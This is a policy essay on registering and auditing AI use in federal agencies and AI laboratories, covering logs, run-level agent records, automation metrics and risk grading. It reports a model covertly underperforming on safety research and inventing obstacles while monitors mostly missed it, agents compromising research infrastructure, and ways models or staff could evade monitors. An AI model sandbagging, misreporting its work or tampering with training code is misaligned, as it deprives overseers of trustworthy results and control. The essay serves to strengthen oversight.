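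Model-serving logs come from the software that receives requests and runs the model. They can record the time of each request, the account that sent it, the model version and the amount of text in and out. In this case, they might show thousands of requests every night from an unregistered program. The program's purpose would be harder to establish unless the laboratory also kept the text of the requests. If a researcher copied the model's weights and ran them on a separate group of machines, the logs would not include requests to that copy.

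Computing budgets could reveal that private copy. Laboratories have to divide scarce chips among their teams, so they have a practical reason to record how many chips each project used and for how long. A large block of computing time that matches no entry in the register is worth investigating. But the amount of computing time a use takes is a poor guide to its importance. An agent that changes one line of a safety test takes almost none, and a team could easily run it within the budget for an approved project.

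Code repositories, which store a company's software and its change history, would be the best place to find this agent. They could show the script that calls Version 2, the instructions the script gives it and the test files the agent edited. They could also show where the agent's work went, which the other records rarely do. However, an engineer might submit the agent's changes under their own name. Repositories would also miss uses that leave no code behind, such as a manager asking a model which experiment to fund.

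The laboratory would learn most by combining these records. It could give every use in the register a number and require programs to send that number with each request to a model. Software could then find requests without a number and send them to the responsible team for an explanation. The proportion of requests without a number would also help in estimating how many uses are missing.

A stricter version would block requests without a number, which would prevent most accidental omissions. The Marshals Service similarly requires staff to get approval before they use a facial recognition system. Busy engineers would still be tempted to reuse a number that already worked, so the laboratory would need to compare each entry with the logs. For example, heavy traffic at three in the morning would need an explanation if the entry describes an assistant that suggests bug fixes during the working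 day.

Researchers also need to try out ideas quickly. The laboratory could issue temporary numbers that expire after a week or two and give no access to important systems. If an experiment became regular work, the team would have to register it to keep it running.

Searching the records can catch honest mistakes, but it can catch deliberate omissions only if the people searching do not answer to the teams they are checking and those teams cannot edit the logs.

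### Deciding in advance what to keep

A search can find only records that still exist, and an agency may have deleted its logs of employees' AI use. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, such a log does not become a federal record merely because the agency keeps it. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures the log and uses it to investigate an employee. Until a log becomes a federal record, the agency can generally delete it without the approval that deleting a federal record requires.

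Agencies can destroy even some official records, those they need for less than 180 days, as soon as the records stop being useful, unless they need them for legal or financial reasons. The National Archives also notes that some AI products let users turn off logging. Text that an employee leaves on an outside service such as ChatGPT does not necessarily count as received by the agency.

These rules suit an archive, which needs to preserve evidence of government business but not every passing question to a chatbot. They are much less useful for finding AI uses that nobody reported. A log is protected from deletion once someone decides to use it, but an investigator looking for an unknown use may not think to request the log until months later, and the agency may have deleted it by then.

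Laboratories face the same problem on a shorter timescale. A laboratory that deleted its logs after 30 days, the minimum in the Future of Life Institute's survey question, would have logs for only the last month of a three-month reporting period. If a team ran an unregistered agent in the first month and then shut it down, the evidence would be gone before anyone wrote the summary for the state.

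Keeping everything forever would create other risks. The text of requests may contain unreleased research, personal information or security details, and anyone who stole several years of it could learn a great deal about how the laboratory works. The laboratory could delete the text fairly soon and keep only the time, account, model version, register number and amount of computing for each request. Keeping this shorter record for a year would cover four quarterly reports and leave some time to check the earlier ones.

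The laboratory should set these periods before staff start using a model, because some internal models may be used for only a few weeks. It also needs a way to stop deletion as soon as someone reports an incident. If a team has a good reason to switch logging off, the system should still record who did so, when and for which model, because an investigator may later have no other evidence.

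## Recording autonomous research agents

A register entry for a research agent can be accurate and still leave out most of what the agent did. A researcher might ask an agent one evening to find out why a training run has become unstable. The agent reads the run's logs, comes up with several possible causes and starts a separate agent to test each one. Those agents write code and launch small experiments, and by morning the first agent has proposed a change to the training software. The register would have one entry for diagnosing training runs, regardless of how many agents did the work.

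### Why a yearly list suits agents badly

Yearly updates are tolerable for software that sorts benefit claims in much the same way all year, but laboratories' use of agents changes much faster. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* measures use by the amount of text AI generated per active staff member. In the research department, the median was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. An inventory entry written in November might still have named the right tool in June, but it would not have shown how much its use had grown.

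Agents also work in parallel. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time doesn't measure output, since an agent can spend hours on an approach that fails. But to watch all of this work as it happened, each researcher would have had to follow about three agents at once and do nothing else.

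In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) describes people giving work to agents that then pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. The person who started the first agent may not know how many sub-agents are running.

Permissions can change within weeks, so a yearly entry would show only those in force on the day someone filled it in. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it confined its Astra model to higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

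OpenAI moved computing power just as quickly. In the training work it analysed, it assigned 59.2% less computing power to Astra-class models the following week and 17.2% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A register that covered only Astra would have shown a sharp slowdown, even though most of that computing power had moved to other models.

Agents may also help build the models that replace them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards a system that could design its own successor without people, though the company says it has not reached that point. Even now, a misbehaving agent could tamper with training data or code. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that the damage could compound and be hard to detect. Investigators who found a fault in a model would need to know which earlier agents had worked on it, perhaps long after those agents had stopped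 running.

### How much research agents do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published estimates of how far they have automated their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how companies allocate computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

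A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its internal work. Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the "led" level, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached full autonomy.

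The estimate has weaknesses. Claude was judging work by Claude, and a decision that two researchers made over lunch might not appear in any document. The total also depends on the weight given to each category, because choosing the next big experiment matters more than tidying a chart.

OpenAI's best-known figure instead measures agents' success at research tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up of 18 November with the same main title, the company estimated that agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

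OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November estimate used the same method, this exclusion could matter. For example, if agents attempt 100 tasks, 50 have unclear outcomes and 23 of the rest succeed, the success rate is 46%, even though only 23 of the 100 tasks are known successes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention.

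Comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 46% therefore does not show which company has automated more. Anthropic estimated the share of its work that AI leads, while OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed at assigned tasks of a particular length. A laboratory that assigned its agents only two such tasks in a month, one of which they completed, would score 50% on OpenAI's measure and close to zero on Anthropic's.

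Neither figure measures whether research is getting faster. METR examined that question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

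METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

### Fourteen ways to measure automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some track how much research AI does or how fast AI is improving. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

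| Metric | What it measures | Data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI does tasks such as replicating papers | Test scores, ideally with human scores | Tests are tidier than real work, and answers can leak into training data |
| Human–AI comparisons | Whether people, AI or mixed teams do best | Matched trials with skilled staff | Results depend on the tasks and the people recruited |
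| Sabotage drills | How often oversight catches a model told to misbehave | A safe copy of real workflows | The model might never misbehave unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Results of staged situations | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Results at several computing budgets | The cause may be better data or larger training runs |
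| Staff surveys | Productivity gains that staff report | Regular questionnaires | People misjudge their own gains |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | A survey with each approval | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Time allocation | Hours spent on research or on directing and checking AI | Software that tracks researchers' screens | It misses mental effort and thinking away from the screen |
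| Defect reviews | Share of AI's work with faults, by level of oversight | Samples of AI-generated work and later fault reports | Existing checks may be better at catching human errors |
| Subversion incidents | AI's attempts to sabotage real work or hide misbehaviour | Monitoring and incident reports | An AI that hides well lowers the count |
| Researcher numbers | Headcount, seniority and spread of performance | Personnel records | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
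| Computing by activity | Split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Computing records sorted by purpose | Customer demand can change the split |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Company accounts | Chip prices can change it |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Access rules from every team | Approval may be a formality |

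The capital share can be misleading because it can rise without agents doing any more work. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million of its research budget on computing and $400 million on everything else, giving a capital share of 60%. If computing prices rise by half, the same computing costs $900 million and the share rises to 69%.

Staff surveys are easy to run but provide weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing and lack of detail of its questions. It also cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic staff put their average productivity gain from Mythos Preview at fourfold. That is well above METR's later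 estimate that model improvement had doubled in speed, though the two figures measure different things.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, they would be concerned if AI took a larger part in important decisions while faults in its work became more common. They also warn that many of the metrics describe automation that has already happened. A laboratory might automate nearly everything and still wait for people to choose the research direction. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

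Permission lists, defect reviews and subversion incidents are the most useful of the 14 for a register, because a laboratory can link them to particular agents. Headcount and capital share cannot help an investigator identify which agent changed a safety test, for example.

### Identifiers and activity logs

The idea of identifying and logging individual agents predates these metrics. In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, considered agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems*, a related paper from the same year, proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information attached for anyone who dealt with it. For example, a shop that received an order from an agent might want to know who was responsible for it.

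Since then, monitoring has become routine in at least one laboratory. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time system had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of the most urgent, or around one in 2,000 of those flagged.

A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behavior. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

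Chan and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has proposed a standard for marking which parts of a program AI wrote. Such labels would make defect reviews much easier, since staff often edit an agent's code before using it. But they would not cover the many agents that only read files, run tests or give instructions to other agents.

### A record for each run

A laboratory could keep its register of uses and add a smaller record for each run. A run would begin when a person, a schedule or another agent starts an agent on a task, and end when that agent stops. If the agent started others, each would have its own record, which would include the record number of the agent that started it. Every record would also include the register number of the use it belonged to.

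| Field | What the laboratory would record | Origin | Closest part of the 2025 federal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run number | This run and the run that started it | Adapted from the 2024 identifier proposals | Identifier for the whole use |
| Model version | The exact model, including any missing safeguards | Chan and colleagues, for incidents only | None |
| Purpose | The task and where the results go | Charnock and colleagues; Maheshwari and colleagues | Problem to solve |
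| Responsible person | Who must answer for the run | New | Contact address |
| Permissions | What the agent could read, change or launch | Chan and colleagues; Maheshwari and colleagues | None |
| Computing budget | The limit and the amount used | New, adapted from Chan and colleagues' company-wide measure | None |
| Longest unattended run | Longest stretch without human steering | Charnock and colleagues | None |
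| Agents started | The total and the most running at once | New | None |
| Share of changes reviewed | Changes checked by people, by AI only or by nobody | Charnock and colleagues; Chan and colleagues | Independent review, for high-impact uses only |
| Incidents | Blocked, unauthorised or suspicious actions | Chan and colleagues; Maheshwari and colleagues | None |

Keeping all ten fields together for every run is a new suggestion, as are the three fields marked "new". The published proposals mostly cover companies, models or incidents rather than individual runs.

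The federal form includes a field for the type of AI. Entering "agent" there would distinguish agents from chatbots, but it would not show how many agents are in use or whether they make edits themselves or only suggest them.

Staff could not fill in these records by hand at the volumes Anthropic reports. Software could fill in the model version, permissions, computing use, running time and number of agents from existing systems. The person starting the first run would state its purpose and accept responsibility for it, and all runs that followed from it would keep the same purpose and responsible person unless somebody changed them.

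Laboratories could record each agent's purpose by choosing from a shared list. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has divided AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI has used this scheme to sort its agents' output, and found that high-level planning made up a very small part of it. But a short plan can matter a great deal, so the amount of text an agent produces is a poor guide to its influence.

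The computing budget is probably the hardest field to fake. Wheatley reports that Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A run that used five times its budget would be worth questioning even if every other field looked normal.

The longest unattended run is easier to manipulate. If any message from a person resets the clock, an engineer who types "continue" every hour can turn a two-day run into 48 short ones. The laboratory should reset the clock only when someone examines the work or changes the instructions, though it would still have to trust that a person who opened the file had read it.

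A percentage in the review field doesn't show which changes went unreviewed. If people check 95 of an agent's 100 changes, the other five might all be to the tests used to decide whether the next model is safe. The record should therefore list every unreviewed change to training or testing software, alongside the percentage.

Chan and colleagues would record, for each incident, what the AI attempted, when, in what context, how staff detected it, how severe it was and why it seems to have happened. The cause is difficult to establish because an agent that deletes the wrong file, for example, may have misunderstood its instructions. Maheshwari and colleagues favour a low threshold for reporting odd behaviour, so that staff record warning signs before anyone has proved misconduct. This would fill the record with false alarms, but staff can dismiss those later, and a higher threshold could leave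 real problems unrecorded and impossible to investigate.

### 10,000 agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows how much a yearly list can miss. On 8 September 2026 the company published a solution to the prize problem about these equations. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

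The agents worked for at most 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour days, if all 10,000 ran the whole time. If OpenAI instead started agents as it needed them and each ran for nine hours on average, the total would be 90,000 agent-hours. The published numbers fit both cases, and only the agents' start and stop times could distinguish them.

| | Yearly inventory | Quarterly risk summary | Run-level record |
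|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Mathematical research", if the research exemption did not remove it | Mentioned only if relevant to an assessed risk | The Navier–Stokes problem |
| Scale | No field | Perhaps a general remark about many agents | About 10,000 agents, with the number running at any time |
| Duration | Start date of the use | Probably nothing | 88 hours, with the longest unattended stretch |
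| Permissions | No field | A general account of safeguards | What each group of agents could read, change and launch |
| Human review | Nothing, unless high-impact | Perhaps the usual review policy | Which results people checked, and when |
| Incidents | No field | Those that affected the risk assessment | Every blocked or suspicious action |

The effort lasted about 1% of a year. A company could run several like it between federal-style inventories and still truthfully report them as one use. The quarterly summary would come sooner, but it covers catastrophic risk, and a laboratory might reasonably decide that a mathematics project posed none. The regulator would then not learn that the company had shown it could organise 10,000 agents on one problem. That ability might matter a great deal if the company next applied it to training a better model.

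Run-level records might also have helped with a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. A list of the files and databases the agents could access would show whether they could have read those prompts during the run. To check whether the model had learned from the prompts in training, an investigator would also need the exact model version and the records of its training data.

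Nobody would want to read 10,000 separate records, so the parent record could include totals, and an investigator could open the others when something looked wrong. If one agent tried to reach a forbidden server, its parent number would lead the investigator to the agent that had given it the job.

### Work assigned and work done

Even complete records can mislead if an agent does not try its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work than it could have on some safety research, without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

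On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research to make models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks were uncomfortable, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI said that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

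A run-level record of one of these tasks could look ordinary, with the correct model, purpose and permissions, a normal amount of computing and no incidents. A person might even have reviewed the code and accepted the agent's explanation of why the job was harder than expected.

The same problem affects attempts to measure whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. Suppose a laboratory gives Astra 1,000 safety tasks and 1,000 matched capabilities tasks. Its records of assigned tasks would show an even split. But at OpenAI's completion rates, Astra would finish about 100 safety tasks and 160 capabilities tasks, so safety would make up 38% of the completed work.

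Laboratories should therefore add the result to each record and have somebody other than the agent grade it. They should also record open refusals separately from failures. If staff treat both as poor performance and train the model to avoid them, it may learn to hide its objections.

To detect a gap of this size, a laboratory would have to pool results across many runs rather than grade single runs. On a task with 20 graded items, an agent with Astra's rates would be expected to complete two items under one description and about three under the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. A standard calculation suggests that the laboratory would need roughly 500 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and more if items within a task tend to succeed or fail together. It would also have to keep the model versions separate and give some of the same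 tasks to agents under a different description.

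## Deciding which uses are high-risk

Nobody can closely examine 3,611 federal entries or the records of 10,000 agents. A tracking system therefore needs to grade uses by risk, so that the riskiest get more scrutiny and stronger safeguards. In the federal system, each agency decides whether its own AI uses are high-impact.

Whether a use counts as high-impact determines what the agency must do. Under OMB's 2025 memo, an agency must test a high-impact use before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. Someone who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. If the agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI or get a waiver from its own Chief AI Officer. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. If an agency decides a use is not high-impact, it avoids these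 requirements and at most has to explain its decision in writing.

### How the federal test changed

OMB narrowed its test for high-risk uses in 2025, but by less than Brookings's description suggests. Brookings describes a change from uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, in 2024, to uses that are "the principal basis" for them, in 2025. OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, already used "a principal basis" in its definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. The looser phrase applied only to lists of purposes, such as predicting crime, that agencies had to presume were risky. In 2025 OMB applied the "principal basis" test to its list as well.

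Suppose a parole board uses software that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. In 2024 the agency had to presume that the software was rights-impacting if the score significantly influenced decisions, even if board members also read each prisoner's file. Only the Chief AI Officer could set that presumption aside. Since 2025 the agency can determine that it bases decisions on the file rather than the score. A lower official can make that determination and notify the Chief AI Officer, who may overrule it.

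OMB had started narrowing the test before Trump returned to office. According to the Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024), the draft 2024 memo covered listed uses that "meaningfully" influenced outcomes. The final version changed "meaningfully" to "significantly" and added the "principal basis" requirement to the definitions.

Agencies have also disagreed about what "principal basis" means. OMB wrote "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have several. At the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not count uses as high-impact if their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. Brookings also found that two Justice Department offices had apparently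 listed the same tool, PATTERN, but graded it differently. PATTERN predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and earlier reports linked it to decisions on early release.

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), Friedler and Selbst conclude that the set of AI covered by the two memos "remains largely consistent", though they note that OMB removed election systems and many educational uses from the list of uses presumed to be high-risk. Software that detects cheating by students could still meet the general definition of high-risk, but an agency that decides it doesn't no longer has to explain why in writing.

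### What happened to the labels

In 2024, agencies flagged 351 uses (16.5% of the inventory) as rights- or safety-impacting. In 2025, they labelled 445 (12.3%) as high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years by agency and name to find out whether agencies had reclassified the same uses.

| Uses | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged in both years | 175 |
| Flagged in 2024, downgraded in 2025 | 32 |
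| Not flagged in 2024, upgraded in 2025 | 8 |
| Flagged in 2024, with no match in 2025 | About 144 |
| Flagged in 2025, with no match in 2024 | About 262 |

The last two figures are each year's total minus the matched uses. Agencies kept the label on about 85% of the flagged uses that Brookings could match, which supports Friedler and Selbst's view that coverage changed little. But the matching misses any use that an agency renamed, and about two-fifths of the uses flagged in 2024 have no match. Some of those may have ended, and others may have continued under a new name without the label.

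Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded uses included machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices. The eight upgrades included tools for medical billing and diagnosis.

Downgrades explain only a small part of the fall in the high-impact share. If agencies had kept the 2024 grades for all the matched uses, the 2025 share would have been about 13%. NASA's decision to list its research explains more, since the share rises to about 14% without NASA's 425 entries. The rest came from other changes in what agencies listed and how they graded it. Matching cannot show how agencies would have graded a new entry under the 2024 test.

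In 2025, OMB introduced a category for uses that are presumed high-impact but that agencies determine are not. Agencies listed 110 uses in it, according to FedScoop. Some of these determinations may well be right, but together they make a large difference to the share of uses labelled high-impact. If agencies had labelled all 110 high-impact, the share would have been 15.4%, close to the 2024 figure.

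Even when agencies labeled a use high-impact, they often left out required information about its safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of this information, counting answers such as "in process" as missing. Hansen reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. Those uses included software that matches fingerprints or faces across large datasets and tracks vehicles.

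Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, so an unfinished assessment in January did not break the rules. The agencies that removed labels around the deadline may have been correcting mistakes in good faith, or they may have wanted to keep systems running without the safeguards. When an agency decides that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, OMB requires it to publish a summary of its reasons. Those summaries are the best place to look for evidence of why a label was removed.

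When a laboratory changes the risk grade of a use, it should keep the old grade in its register, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who decided. An auditor could then find every downgrade without matching the names of uses between years, and could count how many came just before a deadline.

### The agencies' reasons and the critics' replies

Agencies have a reasonable case for not rating many uses as high-risk. OMB acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 memo that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. NASA, which uses AI mostly for research, told FedScoop that it had assessed three potentially high-impact uses and decided that none met the criteria.

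Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the definition could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. The person making a decision usually considers other things besides the AI's output, so it "can be really hard to tell" whether that output is a principal basis for the decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. That test would be clearer, but it would cover even a spell checker used to write up a decision, unless OMB excluded minor tools.

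The Small Business Administration's inspector general believed that a fraud-detection pilot met the definition of high-impact, but managers disagreed, Bracken reports, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". The agency had also left the pilot out of its inventory. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraud against government services. Choosing whom to investigate affects people even if, as the managers could argue, a flag only gives investigators a lead. A business owner whom the model wrongly flagged might have to answer questions that other borrowers never face.

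The agency had no working process for identifying high-impact uses when its managers gave that answer. It has since agreed to create one. Even if the pilot was high-impact, it might have been exempt as a small, temporary trial, but only if the Chief AI Officer had certified it.

On 27 August 2026 the government's personnel office tried to settle the question for hiring. Its director, Scott Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised that four kinds of use are generally not high-impact:

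- drafting job announcements and related material
- supporting the evaluation of applicants
- checking files before a job offer
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate

The advice is the office's opinion, and OMB's memo prevails if the two conflict.

The office's reasons are practical. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average against a target of 80, writes Starr, the office's chief information officer, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Starr says agencies had been "overly cautious" and treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. An employee who tries a new tool risks blame if it goes wrong, while other people benefit from faster hiring. Agencies that rate their own AI uses can therefore overstate the risk as well as understate it.

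Kupor's test is "functional, not formal", and depends on what actually justifies the decision. If AI summarises a résumé but an official checks the original documents before deciding, the official's review justifies the decision. If the official only approves the AI's output, the use is high-impact even though an official signed off on it. The memo applies the same reasoning to software that ranks candidates, as long as an official can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the applicant's own answers.

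Quinn Anex-Ries of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the memo's clearer instructions but was worried by parts of it (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). He said a tool that summarises and recommends candidates could have "a pretty big bearing" on who gets the job without being subject to the safeguards. He also pointed out, as the memo does, that a high-impact label does not ban a tool.

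The functional test is good but hard to apply, because it depends on whether the official would have reached the same result without the AI summary, which nobody can observe. An agency could get some evidence by deliberately putting errors into a sample of summaries and counting how many the officials catch.

A laboratory could do the same with its research agents. Suppose an engineer approves 100 of an agent's code changes in ten minutes, or six seconds each. If the laboratory planted 20 faults among those changes and the engineer caught two, the laboratory should grade the agent as though nobody reviewed its work, even if the register describes the agent as supervised.

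### "Extensively" and the computing threshold

California's and New York's laws give laboratories even less guidance for judging their own internal use. The rule on reviewing safeguards before a laboratory uses a model "extensively" does not define that word, so each laboratory decides when its own use is extensive.

A laboratory could overlook a high-risk use if it measured "extensive use" by quantity, such as the number of staff who use the model or the hours it runs, which is the most natural reading of the term. Suppose 3,000 employees use a new model to summarise meetings, while one team lets it rewrite the software that trains its successor. The summaries are the more extensive use, but the team's agent could do far more damage. A laboratory that counted users could give the agent access to its training software before most staff had tried the model, and still say that extensive use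 had not begun.

A vague word has some merit, because a fixed number of users might have made sense in 2025 but very little sense a year later, when a few researchers could direct thousands of agents. But a company can avoid both vagueness and an outdated threshold by defining the word in its own framework, with a definition that covers what the model has permission to do. The state could then hold the company to that definition.

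The laws' other test, the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, is much more precise. A laboratory can calculate a model's total from its own records, and the total stays the same however badly the model does on an evaluation. These are advantages when deciding which companies must report.

Training compute is a worse guide to the risk of a particular use. OMB took nearly the opposite approach for federal agencies, ruling that a system can count as AI even if it has few parameters or little training data. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that estimates patients' health risks with logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. In an AI lab, a small model that monitors a powerful agent can be just as important.

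The threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes only 5 × 10²⁵, which would fall below the threshold. And a threshold based on training cannot reflect changes in what a finished model is allowed to do.

### Means, motive and opportunity

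Maheshwari and colleagues propose grading internal systems by risk instead. They want laboratories to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The argument has to show only that using the system internally adds little to the risk from AI that the public can already use.

Their template covers both misbehaving models and insiders who misuse them. Either could sabotage AI research, cause a catastrophe such as a large cyberattack, or copy the model's weights outside the laboratory's control. The table gives the main evidence on means, motive and opportunity for each.

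| Source of harm | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ability to do the damage and hide it, including reasoning that staff cannot read | Cheating on tasks, misbehaviour in staged situations, signs of deception inside the model | Permissions, monitoring, and results of tests in which models try to defeat the controls |
| An insider | Help with weapons or hacking beyond what public models give | Background checks, past security violations | Number of people who can reach the weights or versions with fewer safety filters |

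Harm requires means, opportunity and motive, so in principle strong evidence that a model lacks any one of them would be enough. Maheshwari and colleagues still ask for evidence on all three, because the argument for each can fail. An argument that a model lacks the means is the most likely to weaken as models improve. Controls on opportunity may have undiscovered flaws, so they need to be tested with regular attacks. Maheshwari and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, when models may have both the ability and the access to do harm. Motive is also hard to measure, since a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested.

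Federal agencies' "principal basis" test concerns how much a decision depends on AI. The three factors are better suited to a laboratory, where an agent can do damage without anyone making a decision based on its output. But they are harder to turn into a single grade, because two reviewers could agree on all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether its motives were worrying.

### When to send a new report

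A laboratory cannot write a full safety case every time somebody edits a prompt, so Maheshwari and colleagues offer a decision tree with three questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the system pose a higher risk than any system the laboratory has released? | Go to question 2 | No report beyond what the law already requires |
| 2. Is the previous safety case no longer valid? | Send an update within 14 days | Go to question 3 |
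| 3. Have three months passed since the last report? | Send a quarterly report | Wait |

A system poses a higher risk if it is more capable than the released ones, has fewer safety and oversight features, or was trained in a new way that makes bad motives harder to rule out. A system that the laboratory has already assessed does not become higher-risk just because of a minor change, for example if staff revise its standing instructions, repair a faulty tool or give it one extra tool. The laboratory may mention such changes in its next quarterly report.

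The laboratory needs a new safety case if it has no earlier one, if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has risen since the last report, or if a serious and unforeseen incident has occurred. It sends a full update if the old argument has largely failed and a shorter one if only part of it has.

The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up to a large one. If little has changed, the laboratory can mostly repeat its previous report. A model above California's computing threshold should get at least a brief report, even if it is no riskier than public models.

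### A released model that can edit training code

In the earlier coding-agent example, the laboratory sells Version 1 and also uses it internally. The training team uses it to suggest changes to training data, and a person approves each change. The laboratory has assessed this arrangement. The team then adds one tool, which lets Version 1 write directly, without approval, to the code that trains the next model.

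The laboratory could answer no to the first question by arguing that nothing important has changed. Version 1 has the same abilities, safety filters and training as before. The only difference is one new tool, which is the example Maheshwari and colleagues give of a minor change. The laboratory would then never reach the second question.

Anyone answering the second question would easily have noticed the change. Version 1 now has an opportunity to tamper with its successor that it did not have the week before, so the old safety case no longer holds. But the decision tree puts this question, which is about opportunity, after one that barely mentions opportunity.

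A careful laboratory would probably answer the first question differently. The internal system does seem riskier than the public one, because no customer's copy of Version 1 can edit this training code. Without the approval step, it also arguably has fewer oversight features. Maheshwari and colleagues presumably did not intend the exception to cover a tool this powerful, since elsewhere in the proposal they count released models with "expanded access" as internal use that needs attention. But the exception is loose enough that a laboratory that would rather not report could use it, and the regulator might hear nothing for three months, or ever.

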